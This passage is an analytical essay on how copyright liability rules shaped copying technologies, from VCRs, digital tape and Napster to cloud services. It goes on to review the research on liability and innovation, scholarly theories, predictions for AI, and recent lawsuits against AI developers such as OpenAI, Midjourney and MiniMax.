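Section 512 also protects a service only if it accommodates "standard technical measures", which copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. Congress hoped that copyright owners and internet companies would develop these measures together. To qualify, a measure must come from a broad consensus of both groups, reached through an open and voluntary process. It must also be available to everyone on reasonable terms and not impose substantial costs on services. When the U.S. Copyright Office studied the law in 2020, no measure had qualified.

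The bargaining positions explain much of this. Electronics manufacturers had accepted the serial-copy chip because they wanted to stop worrying about lawsuits. Internet companies already had the safe harbour, and its condition about technical measures didn't require them to do anything until a standard existed. Agreeing to a standard would only have added to their duties, and they could decline because the statute required a broad consensus. The limit on costs also ruled out any filter that was expensive to run.

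Content ID could not serve as the common standard because YouTube built it alone and decides who may use it. The largest copyright owners already had access, so they needed a common standard less than small owners did. In 2022 two senators proposed letting the Librarian of Congress choose measures that services would have to accommodate, without waiting for a consensus. Congress did not pass the bill.

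### Safeguards, evasion and over-blocking

Designers could evade liability most easily when it depended on something they could remove without losing users. The Napster ruling had this weakness because people could still trade songs through a program that had no central index. A rule based on knowledge can fail in the same way unless judges treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Aereo could not escape as easily because the Court compared its whole business with a cable company's.

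YouTube built the most elaborate safeguard while it faced a billion-dollar claim and did not yet know whether the safe harbour would protect it. It also had the engineers to build a filter and a way to earn money from the matches. Deliberately recreating that uncertainty would be poor policy, because a company with less money might have closed. De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, in *The Economics of Online Copyright*, propose a steadier incentive. In their model, a platform that can avoid liability by obeying notices spends too little on its filter. They would therefore charge it a set amount for every infringement found, whether or not anyone had sent a notice. The amount would have to reflect what users gain from the material, or the platform would block too much.

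Sites were most likely to over-block when neither they nor the complainant risked much by removing lawful material. An American host may lose its safe harbour if it wrongly leaves up a film, but it rarely faces a penalty for wrongly taking down a home video. Section 512 penalises only people who knowingly lie in a notice, so careless senders have little to fear. De Chiara and colleagues propose penalising a copyright owner whenever a court agrees with a platform that refused to remove something. This would work only if platforms refused doubtful requests and some of the disputes reached a judge. On YouTube in 2025, rights holders had to sue or give up on 10,698 claims, and fewer than 1% of those claims led to a lawsuit.

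## Did liability rules speed up or slow down investment and adoption?

In the *Grokster* case, Justice Breyer worried that inventors would hold back if they had to guess how a judge would later treat their product. A few researchers have tried to measure whether liability has this effect by looking at venture capital, patents and new products. Records of how quickly people bought copying machines are a cruder test.

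### Venture investment after Cablevision

The 2008 ruling in favour of Cablevision's remote recorder also mattered to cloud computing companies, which store files and run programs for customers on distant servers. If Cablevision had lost, copyright owners could have argued that these companies directly infringed whenever a customer stored a film. Lerner (2011), in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud*, compared venture investment in American cloud companies with investment in the European Union, where the ruling had no force. He identified 243 companies worldwide, mostly by searching a commercial database for the word "cloud" in their business descriptions, and compared the ten quarters before the ruling with the ten after.

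American cloud companies received an average of $131.0 million a quarter in venture capital before the ruling and $184.7 million afterwards, a rise of 41%. The European average rose 27%, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. Because total venture investment fluctuates widely, Lerner based his main estimate on cloud companies' share of venture investment in information technology. That share rose from 3.19% to 6.35% in the United States and from 1.17% to 1.76% in Europe. The American rise was 2.57 percentage points larger, which he converted into about $730 million of extra investment. Other versions of the calculation gave estimates from $728 million to $1.3 billion.

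These estimates are surprisingly large. Lerner attributed roughly 40% to 70% of the $1.85 billion or so that American cloud companies received over the ten quarters to one appeals court ruling. Even his lowest estimate exceeds the entire increase over the earlier rate, about $540 million. His method implies that without the ruling, cloud investment would have fallen to about $112 million a quarter as investors cut back on technology. This is plausible, since the financial crisis worsened sharply weeks after the ruling, but nobody can check it. If American cloud investment had instead grown by 27%, as Europe's did, the ruling would account for only about $180 million.

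The comparison also rests on just two regions, and Europe's total was so small that a single deal could change it noticeably. Anything else that favoured American cloud companies from the middle of 2008 would look like an effect of the ruling. Lerner found no similar rise among American internet companies in general, which makes a broad internet boom an unlikely explanation, but a boom in cloud computing alone could still explain the result. When he added companies that sell software, hardware or platforms "as a service", the effect was no longer statistically significant. He had expected this because such companies rarely store other people's copyrighted works, but a sceptic could answer that the finding depends on which companies count as cloud companies.

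The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) commissioned the study. Its members include Google and Microsoft (IP-Watch, *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment*, 2011), which both had reason to want a lenient rule.

A later version, Lerner and Rafert's *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), is more convincing about cause. It was funded by CCIA, Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. Over the two days around the ruling, the shares of 25 listed American companies with cloud businesses gained 1.2% to 1.4% more than the market would have predicted, and 18 of the 25 did better than predicted. Other events are less likely to affect a result over two days than over ten quarters. The paper also found a significant rise in investment in companies that rent out storage and computing power, whose customers may well store films and songs, but not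 in companies that sell software over the internet. Cloud companies in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding, gained more than those elsewhere in the country, a pattern that general enthusiasm for cloud computing would not easily produce.

The evidence from France and Germany is much weaker. In 2008 a Paris court stopped Wizzgo, an online video recorder, and from 2006 German court rulings left the legal status of similar services in doubt. Lerner and Rafert report that cloud investment declined in both countries relative to the rest of the EU. But French cloud companies had received no venture money in the three years before the Wizzgo ruling, and they received $0.45 million a quarter afterwards. German cloud companies received none in the two and a half years before the first German ruling or in the two and a half years after it. The relative decline therefore reflects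 faster growth elsewhere in the EU, which France and Germany might have missed under any copyright rule.

### Investors after Napster

Record companies had given investors a more direct reason to fear copyright law. They sued both Napster and the firms that had invested in it, arguing that these firms effectively controlled the company. A court refused to dismiss the claims, and the investors settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated nine-figure sum, according to Lerner and Rafert. Investors normally risk only the money they put in, but after the Napster suits, those who took a controlling stake in a music service also had to consider whether they might be sued for its users' infringement.

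Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, interviewed 31 chief executives, company founders and vice-presidents about the effects of the Napster litigation, according to Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)*. They came from record companies, technology companies and venture capital firms, and had worked in digital music at the time of Napster or afterwards. Geist (2012), in *Copyright and Innovation*, lists the five losses Carrier concluded had followed: innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing and "magic", by which he meant some of the excitement of discovering music.

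Carrier's interviews help show how a lawsuit might deter investment. Venture investors also told Lerner and Rafert that young companies could not realistically buy licences, because so many people held rights and the owners distrusted companies backed by venture capital. But Carrier chose interviewees for their experience rather than at random, and many had a stake in how others would judge the period. They were also recalling events from about ten years earlier.

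He had no comparison group either, and the timing makes that a serious problem. Napster lost in court in 2000 and 2001. According to Lerner, total American venture investment fell by almost 90% between 2000 and 2002, mainly because the prices of internet and telecommunications shares had collapsed. A digital music company looking for money in 2002 would have struggled even if no record company had sued anyone. To separate the two causes, one would have to show that music companies lost more funding than similar internet companies with no copyright problems.

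Steven Marks, general counsel of the Recording Industry Association of America, disputed the conclusion when he wrote an article about what he called the music business's "Successful Transition to Digital". Techdirt's *RIAA* criticises that article. Carrier replied in *Copyright and Innovation* that Marks was praising technologies the record companies had tried to suppress. Both could be partly right. Licensed services did eventually grow, but that does not show how many others would have appeared, or how much sooner, if investors had been less afraid.

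### How quickly Americans bought video recorders

A liability rule could also slow a technology by making buyers or manufacturers cautious. The Betamax litigation lets us test this because the law changed direction twice while video recorders were spreading. *Selected Communications Media*, a U.S. Census Bureau table, gives the share of American television households that owned a video recorder each February.

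| February | Share with a recorder | Multiple of previous year | Sony's position in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.8% | 1.64 | Had won at trial |
| 1982 | 3.1% | 1.72 | Had lost on appeal |
| 1983 | 5.5% | 1.77 | Had lost on appeal |
| 1984 | 10.7% | 1.95 | Had won in the Supreme Court weeks earlier |
| 1985 | 20.9% | 1.95 | Same |
| 1986 | 36.0% | 1.72 | Same |
| 1987 | 48.7% | 1.35 | Same |

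Ownership nearly doubled in the year before the Supreme Court's ruling and grew by the same proportion in the year after it. Neither Sony's defeat on appeal in 1981 nor its later victory visibly changed how fast people bought the machines. Buyers had little reason to care, since no court had ordered Sony to stop selling and the studios were not seeking money from viewers. But the table does not show what would have happened if Sony had lost in the Supreme Court. A royalty might have raised the price, and a compulsory jamming device might have made the machine less useful.

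Falling prices and film rental also help to explain the rise. Prices fell substantially after the VCR's introduction, according to Puffert's 1994 report for the U.S. International Trade Commission, *Audio and Video Recording and Reproducing Equipment*. Film rental took off in the mid-1980s, which gave people who never recorded anything a reason to buy a VCR. Figures in the Los Angeles Times' *VCR (Very Cool Revolt)* suggest that recording became less important. The average household with a recorder made 10.3 recordings a month in early 1987 and 7.3 in early 1991, while ownership rose from 48.7% to 71.9%. Film rental depended on a different copyright rule, which generally allows someone who buys a lawful copy to rent it to others.

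Rental shops also influenced which recorders people bought. They gave more space to VHS tapes, which already had more users than Sony's Betamax format, so new customers chose VHS too. By 1994 manufacturers had almost stopped making Betamax machines. Sony had won the whole industry the right to sell video recorders, but its competitors gained most from it.

### Why digital audio tape did not spread

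Digital audio tape seems to show the opposite, a machine that the law killed. The American company Marantz announced in June 1987 that it would sell Japanese-made recorders in the United States, but it twice shelved the plan because no Japanese manufacturer would supply them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Digital Machine May Be Obsolete by Time It Arrives* (1988). Puffert attributes the delay in introducing the format to fears of large-scale copyright infringement. Sony supplied American dealers in late June 1990, and the hi-fi magazine Audio (1990) listed one of Sony's recorders at $950.

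The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Sony expected to sell 70,000 digital recorders in the first year, while Americans were buying more than 20 million cassette recorders a year. The Los Angeles Times (1991) later reported that the music publishers' lawsuit against Sony and the lack of prerecorded tapes had dampened sales and kept prices high. People in the industry told the newspaper that manufacturers had concluded digital recording would never succeed without a deal with the music business.

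The 1992 Act gave them that deal, but the public still bought few recorders. Two years later Puffert described digital tape as a format mainly for professionals. By then it was competing with the Digital Compact Cassette, launched in 1992, and Sony's own MiniDisc, launched in 1993. Americans had also bought more than 50 million compact disc players, which could not record, but plenty of music was available for them.

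Digital tape probably lost about three years in which it had few rivals because of the legal dispute. It is much less certain that the format would have succeeded in those years, because cassette decks were far cheaper and good enough for most people. The lack of prerecorded tapes is hard to separate from the dispute, since the record companies that could have supplied them were fighting the format. The same tape did sell for storing computer data, which required nothing from record companies. According to StorageNewsletter, manufacturers shipped 160,200 digital tape drives for this purpose in 1991, up from 65,800 the year before. These sales are consistent with copyright owners having held the format back, but also with the format suiting offices better than homes.

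### Did lenient law build Silicon Valley?

Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, argues more broadly that American judges and legislators deliberately favoured internet companies from the 1990s by limiting their liability for what users did and imposing few privacy duties, whereas Europe and Asia were stricter on copyright, privacy or both. He imagines venture capitalists in 2005 deciding whether to put $100 million into a young site where people share photos and videos. If copyright owners could accuse the site of aiding infringement on a massive scale, or if it had to check posts as a publisher does, the money might all go on damages and lawyers' fees. In his view, American law made this unlikely enough for them to invest.

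Chander's best evidence is about companies and programmers who moved their work to avoid a law. Google and Yahoo kept the servers for their Japanese search engines outside Japan for fear that copying web pages for an index was illegal there. A Japanese computer science professor advised his students to publish their software abroad, which makes sense given the prosecution of Isamu Kaneko over Winny. These examples show that strict law changed where people worked, but they don't show how many companies it kept from starting.

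Other scholars attribute Silicon Valley's success to Stanford and Berkeley, the concentration of investors, close contacts between engineers, or California's refusal to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation* (Stone, 2021) reviews this literature and includes business culture among the main factors. Chander replies that such accounts may explain why California beat Boston but not why American internet companies beat those of other rich countries. That is a fair point, but the United States also had a large market with one main language and far more venture capital, neither of which came from copyright law.

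Chander's comparison combines several legal differences, so it cannot show how much liability mattered compared with privacy law or fair use. Hosting companies in the EU had a safe harbour too, which makes liability for users' uploads a weaker explanation for the gap with Europe. Some leading American internet companies, including Amazon, Yahoo and eBay, started before Congress passed the main protections in 1996 and 1998. Chander warns that a rule that works in one country may not work in another. He acknowledges research awards from Google, one of the companies he writes about.

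Chander and Carrier seem to disagree about whether American copyright law was lenient or harsh, but mostly because they describe different companies. The safe harbour protected sites that hosted videos and removed them on request, while a new music service built around sharing copyrighted songs risked being sued and shut down like Napster. Investors could tell the difference, so lenient treatment of hosting sites probably drew money towards them and away from these music services.

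### Product liability and medical devices

Some of the most careful evidence comes from medical devices. In the early 1990s, patients sued DuPont over a jaw implant for which it had only supplied the raw material. Another company had made the implant and gone bankrupt. The suits alarmed other suppliers of polymers (the plastics and similar materials in implants), and some stopped selling to implant makers. Those sales brought in very little revenue compared with the possible cost of defending a lawsuit.

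*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measures how liability affected invention in this episode. Comparing trends before and after the suppliers' risk surged, it finds a large drop in innovation in medical implants but no significant change in the suppliers' own patenting of polymers. The suppliers could stop selling to implant makers and keep inventing for other customers, but implant makers could not easily replace their suppliers.

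Their result is stronger evidence of causation than Carrier's interviews because the suppliers' risk rose for reasons largely unrelated to what implant inventors were doing. It does not show that every liability rule discourages invention. The suppliers had almost no control over the implants' design, so the threat of liability gave them more reason to leave the market than to make implants safer. A manufacturer that designs a product, by contrast, can reduce its risk by changing the design.

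*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) combined records of lawsuits against leading medical device companies with records of their new products. Both the companies that were sued and others making the same kind of device became less likely to launch new products. The effect did not spread to other kinds of device, and the companies did not file fewer patents. So lawsuits seem to have delayed or stopped particular products without making companies give up research. In a 2024 summary of the work, Galasso and Luo noted that advances in AI and robotics had drawn new attention to the question. But their data cover devices that go through medical regulation, and software companies may react differently.

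### Counting the harm that liability prevents

These studies could measure investment because commercial databases record venture deals, and patents and new products are recorded too. Nobody records the injuries and infringing copies that never happened, so a study can find that liability reduced innovation without showing whether the reduction was worth it.

If medical device companies launch fewer products after a lawsuit, patients may be losing a useful treatment or avoiding a dangerous one, and a count of launches shows the same drop either way. Some of the cloud investment that Lerner attributed to the Cablevision ruling may likewise have come at the expense of copyright owners, who lost the chance to charge for remote recording.

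Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they cannot judge the effect on society as a whole, because they could not observe investment by large companies or the long-run effect on new creative work. They cite a 2011 study by the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found that the weakening of copyright protection in practice since Napster had done little to reduce the supply of good new popular music. His finding is reassuring about one possible harm of lenient rules, though any musicians who earned less from the same songs were still worse off.

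An equivalent study of implants would have to count both the patients who avoided a defective device because of the lawsuits and those who went without a good one because nobody would sell the material to make it.

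## What pattern do scholars see in this history, and what does it predict for AI?

Legal scholars disagree about what best explains why some copying technologies won protection and others lost it: what the copyright owner wants, which industries are bargaining, or whether the toolmaker could have prevented infringement at a reasonable cost.

### Control or payment

Ginsburg (2001) argues in *Copyright and control over new technologies of dissemination* that American courts tend to find no infringement when copyright owners try to eliminate a new medium that judges don't think harms the owners. Courts and Congress are more sympathetic when owners accept the medium and ask for a share of the income.

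The Betamax case fits this pattern well, because the studios wanted to stop sales of a machine that they admitted had not yet harmed them. Radio is the opposite case. In 1924 ASCAP, which collects fees for composers and music publishers, sued a Cincinnati station for broadcasting the song "Dreamy Melody" without a licence. ASCAP won, and within a few years most stations were paying for licences. Wu (2004), in *Copyright's Communications Policy*, reports Ginsburg's explanation that judges did not think ASCAP wanted to destroy radio.

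Napster is harder to fit into this pattern, since the record companies wanted to stop it and succeeded. Ginsburg's explanation for the internet cases is that courts saw unlicensed distribution as keeping copyright owners out of new markets of their own. On that account, the forecast for AI depends on what a judge will consider harmful, which is hard to know beforehand. She also found the reasoning in favour of new media often "strained, not to say disingenuous". If so, judges may have decided who should win before choosing a legal argument.

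Cablevision's remote recorder is also hard to fit to the pattern. The television companies already sold programmes to cable companies, so they probably wanted a fee rather than an end to remote recording, yet they lost. Disney and Universal's suit against Midjourney involves both payment and control, because they want money but also want Midjourney to keep their characters out of its pictures.

### Bargains between old and new industries

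Wu puts more weight on competition. A newcomer finds a better or cheaper way to distribute works than the established industry's, often partly because it doesn't pay for them. The established industry can try to drive the newcomer out by raising its costs, or let it grow and take a share of its profits. Both strategies need the government's help, and nobody knows what courts and Congress will do, so the two sides spend years suing and lobbying before they settle. Courts have often refused to extend copyright to the newcomer, as they did with piano rolls, which pushed both sides to bargain in Congress.

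Radio contradicts part of this account, because the dispute continued after the courts extended copyright. Broadcasters asked Congress for an exemption and didn't get one. They persuaded ten states to pass laws against ASCAP, but judges soon struck those laws down. In 1941 broadcasters boycotted ASCAP's songs, and ASCAP settled an antitrust case brought by the Justice Department. The settlement, as revised in 1950, worked much like a compulsory licence. The industries arrived at a payment scheme even though the courts had given the owners full rights.

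Wu thinks the bargains changed after 1976 because the newcomers were different. Piano-roll makers needed songs, so they bargained for a licence. Sony and the telephone companies sold people the means to copy and had no use for the works, so they wanted protection from lawsuits. An AI developer resembles both because it copies works to train a model, and its users may then produce infringing pictures. On Wu's reasoning, developers would seek a licence or an exemption for training, and a safe harbour for what users do.

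*Digital Copyright* (Litman, 2006) describes how Congress has long let the affected industries negotiate copyright laws among themselves. In 1989 Litman warned, in a passage that Wu quotes, that the participants produce "a scheme designed to protect themselves against the rest of us".

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act is good evidence for her argument. The telephone companies made clear they would block the ban on breaking digital locks unless Congress also limited their liability for what subscribers copied, and in April 1998 the two proposals became one bill. Libraries and other users, who had less to bargain with, got narrow exceptions. A year earlier, Congress had made some non-commercial copying a crime, and no witness testified against that bill.

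The EU's Article 17 fits this account less well, because it became law over the objections of YouTube, which was rich and organised. It shows that industries taking part in the negotiations do not always get a bargain they all accept.

Wu also gives a reason for courts to be lenient. If a judge protects a technology that turns out to be harmful, Congress can correct the mistake, but a technology that a judge has suppressed will have few supporters in Congress. This argument is reasonable for lost royalties but weaker for injuries, because a later statute does nothing for someone who has already been hurt.

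### Ordinary negligence by another name

Menell and Nimmer (2007) argue in *Legal Realism in Action* that the staple article rule has mattered much less than people think. In their view, courts still apply the reasoning of tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, and ask whether the maker could have chosen a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced infringement without too much cost. Sony would have won under that test too, because no such design was available.

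Menell and Nimmer's main evidence is a count of cases. They found one reported decision between 1984 and 2007 that used the staple article rule to protect a technology company from liability for its users' actions, and Congress undid that decision's effect in 1998. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all had some lawful uses but lost. Menell and Nimmer also point out that when Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion, it held back more than $200 million of the price for possible legal costs, although YouTube carried huge numbers of lawful videos.

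The count leaves out lawsuits that nobody filed. A rule that protected makers perfectly would discourage owners from suing and so produce no reported decisions. Menell and Nimmer accept that the Betamax ruling probably restrained copyright owners somewhat. Google's reserve shows that it feared being sued, not that it expected to lose. A judge later ruled for YouTube twice.

The Supreme Court's 2026 *Cox* decision is a more serious problem for the scholars' thesis. Courts can no longer treat a provider as a contributory infringer just because it could reasonably have done more, so the thesis no longer describes the legal rule on contributory infringement.

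Menell and Nimmer's account of who wins is harder to refute, because Cox would also have won under Justice Sotomayor's approach, which kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability. A better test would be a service that, unlike Cox, knows exactly which user is infringing, could easily stop him and has never encouraged him. If courts find that service not liable too, Menell and Nimmer are wrong about results as well as reasons. Their approach is already normal in design defect cases outside copyright.

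### From photocopying to AI

Samuelson (2025) applies this history directly to AI in *Generative AI*. She recalls that in 1982 David Ladd, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, warned that photocopiers, video recorders and home taping were doing great damage to copyright owners, and objected to requiring owners to prove harm. But Samuelson concludes from the cases that followed that a large number of copies does not prove that anyone lost a sale, and that courts look for actual harm or a meaningful likelihood of it.

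Photocopying also shows how a new way of paying can change the law. In the 1970s, American libraries copied journal articles without being held liable. Later the Copyright Clearance Center began selling licences to companies. When Texaco's scientists copied articles, a court ruled against the company because it could have bought a licence. This supports Ginsburg's view that courts favour owners who ask for payment. But Samuelson points out that the court's reasoning can become circular, since an owner's willingness to sell a licence does not show that the copier needs one.

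Samuelson doubts that a payment scheme will work for AI training. GEMA already represented Germany's composers when the tape recorder appeared, but outside music no organisation holds the rights to most of what developers copy. It is often unclear whether the author or the publisher owns the right to license training. The cost of finding everyone who is owed money and dividing it among them would probably far exceed the payments. She adds that large developers might welcome a compulsory fee that smaller rivals couldn't afford, which is the kind of bargain Litman warned about.

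Others expect the Betamax ruling to protect AI toolmakers. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that generative AI surely has substantial lawful uses, which should defeat most claims over what users produce. TechnoLlama, a technology law blog, tends to agree and describes how Microsoft compared language models to the VCR and the player piano in asking a court to dismiss the New York Times's lawsuit. The player piano is an odd choice, because its makers won in court in 1908 but Congress made them pay composers a year later. The Betamax argument works only if a court decides that the user, rather than the developer, made the infringing copy.

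### What the accounts leave out

These accounts rely mostly on famous American lawsuits, which makes conflict look more typical than it was. Rosenblatt and Singer (2026), in *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up*, measured how long American copyright law took to settle around six music technologies. They left out the compact disc, which record companies had helped to design and launch, because it raised no significant new legal question. Products that founders abandoned for fear of a lawsuit are missing too, and nobody knows how many there were.

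Rosenblatt and Singer's figures fall from 70 years for phonograph records and 71 for radio to 8 for sites that host users' uploads. They warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases, and the figures also depend on the dates they chose. They count 18 years for home taping, ending with the 1984 Betamax ruling. Counting to the 1992 Act, which dealt with cassette decks, would make it 26. They say the figure for user uploads would be at least 14 years if they counted the EU's directive. They make no prediction about AI legislation.

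Later explanations can also make the courts' reasons look more uniform than they were. Samuelson's talk attributes the victories of the VCR, the MP3 player and the remote recorder to their lawful uses. But the maker of the Rio MP3 player won mainly because of how a statute defined a recorder, and Cablevision won the remote recorder case because its customers made the copies.

No simple rule fits all the results. Grundig was liable for a recorder that had lawful uses and that it could not control after sale. Amstrad won even though it advertised copying, and the Law Society in Toronto won even though it kept the photocopiers in its own library. Congress usually preferred licences and safe harbours, but it banned the commercial rental of records and software.

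### Five predictions

The history still supports some expectations that AI rulings, laws and products could prove wrong.

1. Courts will spare general-purpose AI tools unless the developer encouraged the misuse. This follows from the Betamax, Amstrad, *Grokster* and *Cox* decisions, and it is what EFF expects. A final judgment against a developer whose model has many lawful uses, with no evidence of encouragement, would count against it. That should include judgments that treat the developer as the direct wrongdoer because of what a user asked for. Otherwise the prediction would survive any defeat that a court described as direct liability.

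2. Liability will follow control and advertising. A developer that runs its model as a service should face more liability than one that publishes an open-weight model and cannot supervise it. A developer that promotes a harmful use should face more than one that forbids it. The prediction fails if courts hold open-weight developers liable for strangers' misuse as readily as they hold the operators of hosted services liable, or if advertising makes no difference to the result.

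3. Legislatures will act late, and will offer conditional immunity or set up a payment scheme. Of the six laws compared earlier, five came at least five years after the public took up the technology. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, a general law on developers' liability before November 2027 would be early and would count against the prediction. So would a law that made developers liable without offering them any protection in return, or one that banned a whole class of tools.

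4. Developers and users will outrun any technology that a law requires. The main example is the copy-limiting chip in digital tape recorders, which Congress required just before music moved to computers. One clear failure is thin evidence, but the reason for it is general. A statute describes the machines that exist when legislators write it, and engineers can build something else. Suppose a law requires a particular filter, or a hidden mark identifying AI-made images. If most of the AI output that people make still passes through it five years later, the prediction is wrong.

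5. Developers will redesign their products around whatever rule courts or legislatures set. Gnutella's authors removed the index that had exposed Napster. Menell and Nimmer quote advice that a lawyer for one of the *Grokster* defendants published in 2003, which told programmers to build in "plausible deniability", split up the functions of their networks and "leave the users alone". Applied to AI, a rule based on knowledge should lead developers to keep fewer records of what users do. A rule based on control should lead more of them to release open-weight models, and a rule based on reasonable design should lead them to add filters. It would count against this prediction if developers behaved the same way under very different rules, or if they did not change their products after a major ruling or law.

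## Who do courts hold responsible when an AI system produces an infringing work?

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. It alleged that OpenAI had copied its articles to train models, and that the models sometimes reproduced those articles almost word for word, which lawyers call regurgitation. The newspaper mainly argued that the companies themselves made the copies that appeared in the models' output. In case a court decided that users made them, it also accused the companies of contributory infringement. This fallback claim survived until the summer of 2026.

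### How the Times lost its claim over users' copies

In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan refused OpenAI and Microsoft's request to dismiss the fallback claim.

The companies argued that the Times had not shown that any user infringed. In a 1998 case, the legal publisher West had lost a similar claim because the only infringer it could identify was its own lawyer. But the Times had filed more than 100 pages of examples and pointed to widely publicised reports of users extracting copyrighted text. Stein found this enough to make infringement by users plausible, and he thought the companies had reason to know about it, partly because the Times had told them.

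The companies also argued that their models, like the Betamax, have substantial lawful uses. Stein answered that OpenAI, unlike Sony, has an "ongoing relationship" with users because its model answers each request. He added that Sony had not built its recorder from other people's works. He compared OpenAI with the *Ben Hur* producer, who had supplied the copied work itself.

Stein had to assume at that stage that the newspaper's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether anyone had infringed. In December 2025 he let a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis go ahead, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025).

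Three months later the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, which left only inducement and services tailored to infringement as grounds for contributory liability. OpenAI asked Stein for judgment on that basis in June 2026. On 25 June, in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), the newspaper withdrew the claim over users' copies and asked instead to bring a new claim against Microsoft, for inducing OpenAI to infringe and supplying it with tools tailored to infringement. The new claim was about the copies OpenAI made for training.

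On 6 August, Stein refused to let the Times add the inducement and tailoring theories. Microsoft (2026) quoted his reasons in a brief filed the next month: *Cox* had not created these theories, so the Times could have used them from the start, and adding them now would mean reopening the gathering of evidence about Microsoft's intent. He also dismissed the claims about users' copies with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again. *Cox* therefore ended the claim against OpenAI, while the claim against Microsoft failed because the Times raised it too late, and Stein did not decide whether Microsoft had induced infringement.

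Other plaintiffs gave up their claims too. The music publisher Concord had already dropped its secondary claims against the AI developer Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*. Ziff Davis can still refile its claims about newer models such as GPT-5, because Stein dismissed them without prejudice.

A developer's "ongoing relationship" with its users, which helped the Times in 2025, now seems to count for much less. *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, from the Washington think tank AEI, reads *Cox* as extending the Betamax protection to internet services that keep dealing with their customers. That seems right for contributory infringement, but a developer's control over its service still matters for vicarious liability and may matter in deciding who made the copy.

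Commenting on McCarthy's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, the law professor Eric Goldman had concluded from Stein's 2025 opinion that OpenAI could not avoid liability by blaming users. After *Cox*, it might be able to. If a court decides that users make the outputs, a developer that never encouraged infringement will usually face only vicarious liability. The Times's direct claims therefore matter much more than they did when it filed them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs of outputs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs should be better evidence of how often ordinary users received the newspaper's articles than examples that its lawyers produced.

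### Advertising Spider-Man

Inducement has already helped Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, which sued MiniMax in September 2025. MiniMax is a Shanghai company whose Hailuo AI service makes images and short videos, and it marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the studios' allegations that MiniMax used their characters in promotional material and sponsored tutorials on making scenes like "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

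On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the studios' case against MiniMax. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that he considered the targeted advertising sufficient for an inducement claim. He also let the direct infringement claim proceed. The studios still have to prove their allegations, but their case is strong even after *Cox*, because MiniMax allegedly did roughly what Aimster had done with its tutorial.

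The studios have a harder task against Midjourney, which asked for judgment on the contributory claim in July 2026. The company argues that there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026). *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (MLex, 2026) reports that the studios replied in August that their complaints were full of allegations about Midjourney's intent, and that its motion ignored their vicarious claim. Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October, according to the litigation tracker PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

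The vicarious claim may be the stronger one. Midjourney runs the service and can refuse requests. The studios say it once blocked some of their characters from appearing in videos, then removed the block about two months later. It is less clear whether Midjourney profits directly from infringement. Midjourney says its users have made more than one billion images, most of them unrelated to the studios' works, which makes it resemble Cox, whose customers paid the same whether or not they infringed. But Kronstadt's court is in the Ninth Circuit, where Napster lost because infringing music attracted users. The studios will need evidence that characters like Shrek and Darth Vader similarly attract subscribers.

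Artists have tried to show intent from how a model works. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, illustrators sued several companies over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Judge William Orrick let their inducement claim proceed in August 2024. He relied partly on a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. He also found it plausible that the program's operation "necessarily invokes copies or protected elements of those works". The argument from the program's operation would be weaker under *Cox*, because a program with as many lawful uses as Stable Diffusion is hardly tailored to infringement. The chief executive's statement still helps the artists, though telling people what a model can do encourages infringement less clearly than teaching them to put Spider-Man in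 a video.

Liability can depend on whether a judge considers a whole product or only part of it. Authors accused the chip company NVIDIA of distributing short programs that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA pointed out that its toolkit for building models had many legitimate uses. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that a California judge considered only the download programs and let the claim go ahead in May 2026 because those programs plausibly had no lawful use. The same reasoning could apply to someone who distributes a model trained only to draw one cartoon character, even if the model works as an add-on to a general image generator.

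Frankfurt Kurnit also describes a claim that survived against X, formerly Twitter, which allegedly ignored more than 100 notices from a photographer. The judge distinguished the Cox case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's view that failing to act on known infringement is not enough for liability, and an appeals court might not accept it. Even if an appeals court did, Midjourney could answer that the studios never used its takedown procedure.

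### Who presses the button?

The studios' main claim is that Midjourney makes the copies itself. This is a claim of direct liability, so they do not have to prove that Midjourney knew about a particular picture or wanted anyone to infringe, and the staple article rule is no defence.

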